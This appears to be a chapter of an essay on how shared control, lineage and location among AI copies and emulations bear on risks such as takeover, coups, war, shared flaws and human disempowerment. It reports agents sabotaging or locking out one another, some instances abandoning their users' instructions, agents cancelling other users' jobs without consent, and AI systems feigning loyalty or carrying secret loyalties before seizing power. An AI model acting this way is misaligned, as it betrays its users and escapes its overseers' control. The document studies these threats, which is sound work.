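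Anthropic's most direct test of kinship gave three instances of one model incompatible tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at the start. Over four hours, agents from every model tested came to treat the others as hostile and sabotage their work. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Some of its instances held a contest between the three versions of the program, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions.

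Every group in that experiment consisted of copies of a single model, so common descent can't explain why some groups made peace and others didn't. The cause must be how each model tends to behave, which its developer can change through training.

### Copies with different employers

If one clan serves thousands of owners, it matters how its copies behave when they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with a team of agents that each served one. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a night's computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The best plan was to run the most valuable jobs first.

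| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, able to communicate | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, unable to communicate | 7% | 2% |

(Figures are shares of the best achievable value.)

The model is the same throughout each column, so the losses come from dividing the work among agents with separate users and separate information. Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

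Paliskara and colleagues recovered much of the loss by adding a leader, an agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. Every version of this improved the results, and when they told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. In a simulated clinic, clearer instructions alone raised the share of urgent patients that Opus 5 teams handled successfully from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. Copies with different employers can therefore work well together if somebody gives them compatible rules or a leader they will follow.

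Copies that want the same result can also fail because one lacks information that another has, as the two Alices did at the relief depots. In a test of this, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts so that the ones all four knew favored the wrong option. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

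### A thousand copies and one theorem

Copies with a common task have achieved far more. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a researcher and dozens of agents had written in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 instances of an early version of that model produced another such proof with no researcher directing them. They finished in 28.7 hours, equivalent to more than three years of work by a single instance, and their proof was a seventh as long as the original.

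In the earlier project, the first attempts failed because agents lost track of each other's work and stopped collaborating effectively. For the new run, Anthropic appointed one instance as leader and 999 as helpers, and told the leader to divide up the work. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record what they had finished. They submitted their proofs to a shared file store, where an automatic grader checked them. Each agent needed its own virtual machine, because a shared one ran out of capacity at about 100 agents. The leader received 19 automatic reminders of the time left.

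None of this organisation came from the weights, though the skill to use it did. Anthropic had also made the task easier to divide by listing 59 intermediate results needed for the theorem and providing 47 proofs from the earlier project. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check whether each step is correct, so the team had little to disagree about.

Without such a check, naming a leader may achieve very little. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, and in some runs made one agent the chief executive. The hierarchy made hardly any difference, and all the games were bad.

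Other comparisons suggest that adding copies is often a poor use of money. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) tested six team designs on ten sets of problems using GPT-4.1, and at most one design did better than a single agent with the same tools. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared teams with single agents at building software, using two newer models at two levels of effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in score.

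Communication can make a large difference when agents get clear feedback. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder and a set of unfamiliar puzzles. A team whose members could read one another's notes solved as many puzzles as four times that number of agents working alone, and the advantage grew with the size of the team. Both groups had the same weights, so the gain came from sharing discoveries.

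### Instances and emulations compared

How far these results apply to copied humans depends on what an instance lacks and what an emulation would have.

| | New copy of a person | New instance of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Wants a good future for herself | Mostly pursues the task its user has set |
| Memory | Remembers the original's whole life | Has the knowledge in the weights and whatever its context contains |
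| Divergence | Changes with every experience | Gains a longer context, while its weights stay fixed |
| Who can change or stop it | Depends on the law and on who owns the hardware | Whoever holds the weights and runs the hardware |

The instances that sabotaged one another did so because different users had given them incompatible tasks, not because they had careers to protect. Human copies could fight for the same reason, and also out of personal ambition. But they would also have reasons for restraint that instances mostly lack, such as affection for people who share their memories and concern for their reputation among colleagues who will remember what they did.

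Instances of an AI model are already rather like the workers in Shulman's superorganism, since each starts from the same tested file and most end when their task does. This hasn't united them, because developers train their models to serve whoever instructs them. That training divides the instances, as Caplan expects would happen with docile emulations.

We can learn hardly anything from AI models about how quickly emulations would drift apart, because an instance's weights don't change as it works. Fine-tuned models are a closer parallel, but the studies of related models measure whether they make the same mistakes, not whether they would side with one another. Emulations of different people would probably be less alike than unrelated AI models are, because developers train their models on much of the same text, whereas the people would have had different childhoods. Common descent should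 therefore do more to make emulations alike than it does for AI systems.

Emulations would also remember any agreement their original made before she was copied. Instances of an AI model have to get such a rule from their developer, who can change it for all of them.

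## Which risks depend on which kind of locality

If a developer gave a bad rule to every model it runs, the harm would come from its control over them, whether they descended from one original or fifty. A hidden fault in one widely copied model could do as much damage even if thousands of independent companies ran the copies. People could also lose their economic role to machines that share no controller, ancestor or location. These risks need different precautions, and a precaution against one can make another worse.

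| Risk | Main kind of locality | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| One misaligned AI takes over | Control | How far it depends on suppliers elsewhere |
| A person or small group seizes power | Control | Whether the army's machines share a lineage |
| Powers go to war | Control, divided among a few | Whether one attack could capture most of the machines |
| Most minds share a flaw | Lineage | Whether anyone can repair all the copies |
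| Values lose their variety | Lineage | Rulers or competition can have the same effect |
| Many machines displace humans | None | Who votes, taxes and owns capital |

(A misaligned AI pursues aims that its makers did not intend.)

### A dominant clan and a singleton

Suppose there is an 80% chance that one clan will supply most machine minds. If it does, a singleton follows with a probability of 10%. If it doesn't, the probability is 5%, since a government could still conquer the world or several clans could unite by treaty. These figures are only illustrative. They give an overall chance of

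0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.09

or 9%. Anyone who treats a dominant clan as a singleton would say 80%, which is nearly nine times too high.

The mistake would also distort people's choice of precautions. Halving the chance that one clan dominates would cut the danger from 9% to 7%, but people who made the mistake would expect a cut from 80% to 40%. Checks on power that halved the chance of a singleton, whether or not one clan dominated, would cut the danger from 9% to 4.5%.

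Lineage still matters in this example, because a dominant clan doubles the chance of a singleton. It would matter far more if a project could build the loyal superorganisms that Shulman described. If a dominant clan led to a singleton half the time, the total would be 41%.

In the original example, 89% of singletons arise in worlds with a dominant clan, but nine out of ten worlds with a dominant clan never get a singleton. A historian in a world with both could easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that the clan had made the singleton inevitable.

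### Takeover by one system

Yudkowsky argues for worrying about a single AI by comparing payoffs. In the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he imagined an unfriendly AI that alone has advanced nanotechnology. It gets 10 units of value by sharing the technology and trading, and 1,000 by taking over the universe. An AI that cares nothing for people and has this choice will take over. The danger therefore depends on whether one system ever gets the choice, which is a matter of control.

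Hanson said he would worry less about the AI if manufacturing depended on widely scattered suppliers, if outsiders could watch new technology more closely, and if intelligence consisted of many separate abilities. For example, an AI that needs parts from twenty countries can't safely attack those countries until it learns to do without the parts.

Common descent could help a misaligned AI if copies of it already ran the banks, power stations and weapons, because it would not have to seize them. But the copies would also need a shared aim, and instances of current models have sabotaged one another when their users' tasks conflicted.

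People might also give a misaligned AI an opportunity to take power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a country, considers a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. The coup might succeed until the systems took power for themselves.

### Seizure of power by a few people

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Forethought argues that AI could remove this check by replacing them all with systems loyal to one person. In one of its scenarios, an army facing a foreign rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but give no clear guidance on which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots carry out illegal orders that help the head of state stay in power.

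A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI could also order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would make later ones loyal to him too, until some of them ran an army's weapons. This risk depends heavily on lineage, because a few compromised systems could be the ancestors of an entire AI workforce. Security tests might miss the hidden loyalty, especially if the company understood AI much better than the testers did.

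Forethought also worries about exclusive access to AI. It estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, one project could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030, each working about five times as many hours as a person. A few executives or officials with sole use of these copies could design new weapons, hack an army's robots or look for loopholes in the constitution. They might not need to control much of the army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.

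All of this requires far more capable AI than existed in April 2025, when Forethought published the report. Coups that rely on loyal machines also require governments or armies to deploy those machines widely, which gives legislatures and courts a chance to object.

The more a transition is concentrated in one country, the more there is to gain from seizing that country's government. A coup in most countries would leave the rest of the world free to oppose it, but Forethought thinks a coup in the country that leads in AI could eventually give the coup's leaders effective control of everyone else too.

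### War between powers

A singleton has no equal to fight, so war between powers can happen only if control is divided. The danger may be greatest when control is divided among only a few powers, because one of them can then hope to defeat the rest.

Hanson argued in 2008 that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does. People can see almost any new technology as a race their side must win. A large change also makes the outcome less certain, which frightens whoever is ahead and gives hope to whoever is behind. He pointed to a "vast graveyard" of wasteful government projects that began as attempts to win such races, and asked people not to start a war by talking carelessly about one.

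Yudkowsky replied that the danger depends on how a technology develops. If progress is smooth, nobody gets far ahead, even by working in secret. If it is steeper, one party can pull away when the others stop sharing what they know, so fear of a race can cause one. If it comes in sudden jumps, one party may get the chance to take over even if everyone has shared openly. He expected sudden jumps in AI. Rivals have so far matched one another's models within months, which suggests that sharing and imitation still restrain the leader and that Hanson's advice is worth taking.

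Bostrom and Shulman (2023) describe a new motive for attack in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. An invader who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the computers intact and put them to work, whereas massacring a human population also destroys the country's production. Locality of place strengthens this motive, because an attacker might capture most of a rival's workforce by taking one city.

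They also point out that fast minds could make a human lifetime very dangerous. If emulations running a thousand times faster than humans had one war or revolution per century of their own time, there would be one every five weeks of calendar time. A human would have to survive about 800 of them to reach 80.

Human leaders would have little time to prevent each one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the century after 1925 as if it had happened ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

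### A flaw that most minds share

Exact copies of a digital mind share every weakness. Bostrom and Shulman note that an attacker could experiment on some copies until a manipulation worked, then use it on the rest.

Suppose 1,000 guards each have a 1% chance of falling for a trick. If the guards are unrelated and their chances are independent, about 10 will fall for it, and the other 990 can limit the damage. If they are identical copies in identical circumstances, there is a 99% chance that none falls for it and a 1% chance that all do. On average, 10 guards are fooled in both cases, but only the copies have a realistic chance of all being fooled at once. An attacker who had stolen a copy to practise on could raise that chance well above 1%.

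When AI models share a weakness because they have a common lineage, running them in different places doesn't help, since each model still has the weakness. Using models with separate lineages helps, although models from different companies also share many mistakes.

But variety is dangerous when one bad mind is enough to cause a catastrophe. If each lineage has an independent 1% chance of a hidden flaw that would lead it to release a deadly virus, the chance that at least one has the flaw is 1% with one lineage and 9.6% with ten. Varied lineages are safer for work where a sound majority can correct the rest, such as guarding a building or judging a case. A single, very thoroughly tested lineage may be better for work where one defector can do irreparable harm.

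Locality of control makes a shared flaw easier to repair, because a company that has kept its model's weights private can correct every instance.

### Values that nobody chose

If most minds came from one person, her values would have more influence than anyone's have now. But variety could disappear even if minds came from many lineages, because a ruler could impose one set of values on them all, or competition could eliminate every way of life except the most profitable.

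Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. In one of his examples, digital minds compete for work, and those that concentrate better or are more afraid of failure replace the rest. Traits that don't help them compete disappear, as feet did in whales. In an extreme case that he takes from Bostrom, the minds lose the capacity for conscious experience because it has no economic use. In another example, space settlers who use all their resources to make more settlers outcompete those who don't.

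Assadi thinks that a world government, strong cooperation among many parties, or defences strong enough for a community to ignore its rivals could each prevent this. For example, if a world government has a 30% chance of forming, cooperation has a 30% chance of working without one, and strong defences have a 30% chance of arising if both fail, the chance that none of them arises is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. He doesn't argue for particular numbers, but he observes that someone would have to be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss the danger.

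A world government might stop competition from eroding people's values and then impose its own. Hanson (2012) objects to this kind of solution in a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. He argues that older generations have always had to live with more powerful descendants whose values they dislike, and that faster change makes the conflict worse whether or not the descendants are machines. To guarantee the values of all future minds, someone would have to prevent every team in the world from creating unapproved ones. Hanson is wary of the power this would require, and calls people who want it "value totalitarians".

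A reader answered that human generations disagree about comparatively small matters, such as which god to worship, whereas an AI might want to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computers. This is a good reply about AI designed from scratch, but it is weaker for emulations, who would start with human values and whose drift might look more like an ordinary conflict between generations.

### Displacement without a ruler

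Yudkowsky feared that a population of AIs might cut humans out of its legal system even if no single AI outgrew the others. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, develops a similar worry. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight, and that this need shrinks as AI takes over these roles. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that replaces them with AI, and a government that gets its revenue from machines has less reason to listen to its citizens. People who lose economic power then have less money to spend on politics and culture, which makes further losses harder to resist.

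Forethought's account of coups also starts from the fact that rulers depend on the people under them. In a coup, a leader deliberately takes advantage of no longer needing them. Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it, and an effective number of 1,000 controllers, or even a million, would not protect against it.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains how humans could lose out even in a society that treated every mind fairly. Copying may push wages down towards the cost of running a digital mind, which could be too little to keep a human alive. A basic income for everyone, the usual proposal, might not prevent this. If a government distributes $10 trillion a year among 10 billion humans, each gets $1,000. If 90 billion digital minds also have an equal claim, each recipient gets $100, which might keep an emulation running but wouldn't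 feed a human. Giving the money to whoever would benefit most is worse for humans, since the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

Hanson expects humans to live off their property, which emulations would respect to keep the peace among themselves. But in 2008 he wrote that a system granting most future income to "a few ancients" would not survive, because nobody would enforce it. Humans who did no work and owned most of the capital might closely resemble those ancients.

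Humans may be safer if they ask for a smaller share of resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider a division in which digital minds get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. If the economy had grown a millionfold, the human share would still be a hundred times today's world output. The main difficulty is keeping the agreement once humans are too weak to enforce it.

### How copies could win elections

A clan usually has no way to make or enforce joint decisions. In a democracy where every mind has a vote, the state provides a way to do both. If one clan makes up most of the electorate, shared lineage can legally turn into control without a treaty or an army of the clan's own, because the courts and police will carry out whatever the majority decides.

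Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, they would change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". A clan that started with one person and doubled every week would pass 10 million members in the 24th week, well within a single term of office. If running a copy costs $1 an hour, and a copy needs to exist for only an hour to vote, 10 million votes cost $10 million. Requiring voters to be at least a year old would raise the price to about $88 billion. But that rule would hardly hinder a clan whose members had jobs, because their wages would pay for their computers, and the most employable clan could end up with most of the votes even if it never sought them.

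The clan might not vote as a bloc. If it had 60% of the votes and everyone else opposed it, more than 83% of its members would have to agree for it to win. Copies who work for rival firms in different cities may seldom agree that much about taxes or roads. They would probably agree more often on questions that affect them all in the same way, such as whether copies should have votes.

Manufacturers could exploit the same rules more deliberately. Bostrom and Shulman write that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate their production.

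One remedy that Shulman and Bostrom mention is to make anyone who creates duplicates share her vote with them. Suppose each clan has one vote to divide among its members in the earlier example, with one clan of 6 billion and 400 clans of 10 million each. The largest clan then has 0.25% of the votes and 60% of the population, and a member of a small clan has 600 times as much say as a member of the large one. This prevents rule by one clan, but it makes a majority of the population nearly powerless. It also gives political parties a reason to recruit new originals, because each brings a full vote.

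Other possibilities are quotas on copying, or a bond that parents must post to cover their offspring's needs. Quotas would favour clans that were already large when the quotas took effect, and bonds would favour the rich. Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits by asking what we would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. We would surely restrict this, so restricting the copying of digital minds need not be prejudice against machines.

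Their most ambitious proposal is to create a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold human rights and would design their successors to want the same. This majority would then protect the human minority. But someone who wanted to spread secret loyalties would use much the same method, building a motive into one generation and relying on it to pass the motive on. Everyone else would need a way to find out which motives the makers had chosen and whether anyone had added others.

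### Hanson's law and trade

Hanson accepts that in a local explosion everything would depend on the winning AI's values, which its makers would have to get right before it started to grow. He finds such an explosion very unlikely, so he thinks maintaining good laws and trade matters more than perfecting the values of one mind.

He compares AI developers to people who raise pit bulls, which he thinks society should allow only if they can pay for any harm the dogs do to the neighbours. Developers might have to buy insurance, and insurers would test an AI before covering it. Rival developers could also exchange shares, so that none would lose everything if another succeeded first. These arrangements could work well for harms that a court can assess and an insurer can afford, but not for human extinction or a coup that abolished the courts.

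Shulman thought states in an unstable arms race would need either treaties with inspections or trust in the motives of whoever was ahead, and he preferred treaties. He expected states to be less peaceful once they had no material interest in peace, and to disarm their rivals if they could do it safely.

Yudkowsky found a future without any central authority "obviously abhorrent". Many independent powers would spend huge amounts of energy defending themselves against one another and would race to seize the resources of space. Nobody could stop an owner from torturing captive minds on well-defended computers. He therefore thought a good future needs some rules that hold everywhere, though a singleton might not be the only way to get them.

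Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how far institutions can work without good values. Yudkowsky argued that trade depends on people's sense of honour, and that a society of truly selfish people would have to spend far more on policing itself. Hanson replied that this is true of small groups, but large-scale cooperation depends on institutions and would be just as easy for selfish people.

Hanson's conclusion is most convincing if control and lineage are both widely spread. If he is right that a few hundred clans would do most of the work, the values of those clans would still matter a great deal, because their members would be the judges, police and voters his institutions depend on. Although no single mind would have to be perfect, a serious defect in the most widely copied one could corrupt courts all over the world.

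### Remedies that work against each other

| Remedy | Kind of locality it reduces | What it may worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Buy military and government AI from several suppliers | Control | More companies can build weapons |
| Give many parties access to the best AI | Control | Small groups can do more damage |
| Spread data centres and chip factories among countries | Place | More governments can join a race, and inspectors have more sites to visit |
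| Use varied originals and models | Lineage | There is a greater chance that at least one is dangerous |

Forethought recommends most of the checks on control. Outside experts should audit AI systems for secret loyalties, and companies should protect their models even from their own senior executives. No one person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Governments should avoid putting all advanced AI development into one central project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. That exception could be important, because a single project has no domestic rival to race against and may be easier to guard. However, its leader would be in an excellent position to seize power.

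Sharing access also creates risks. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that rivals and eventually open models will match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. A smaller group could then disrupt important digital systems at a critical moment, which might be enough for some kinds of coup. Sharing the most dangerous abilities among a limited number of parties who can watch one another may therefore be safer than keeping them in one office or releasing them to everyone.

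*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which would make it harder for one government to seize them all. But dispersal can also protect an organisation from governments that have good reason to stop it. Bostrom and Shulman observe that a superorganism with members in several countries could survive action by any one government.

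Bostrom and Shulman also suggest a way for rivals to use common lineage to keep control divided. Two powers that distrust each other could agree on a "treaty bot", an AI committed to enforcing their treaty, and run exact copies of it on both sides. If the more skilled power designed the bot, the other might miss a hidden instruction. They therefore suggest having the less skilled power design it and the more skilled one inspect it, provided the less skilled power can build a good enough bot. Neither power would then have to trust the other to enforce the treaty. But if both had missed an accidental flaw in the bot, the treaty could fail everywhere at once.
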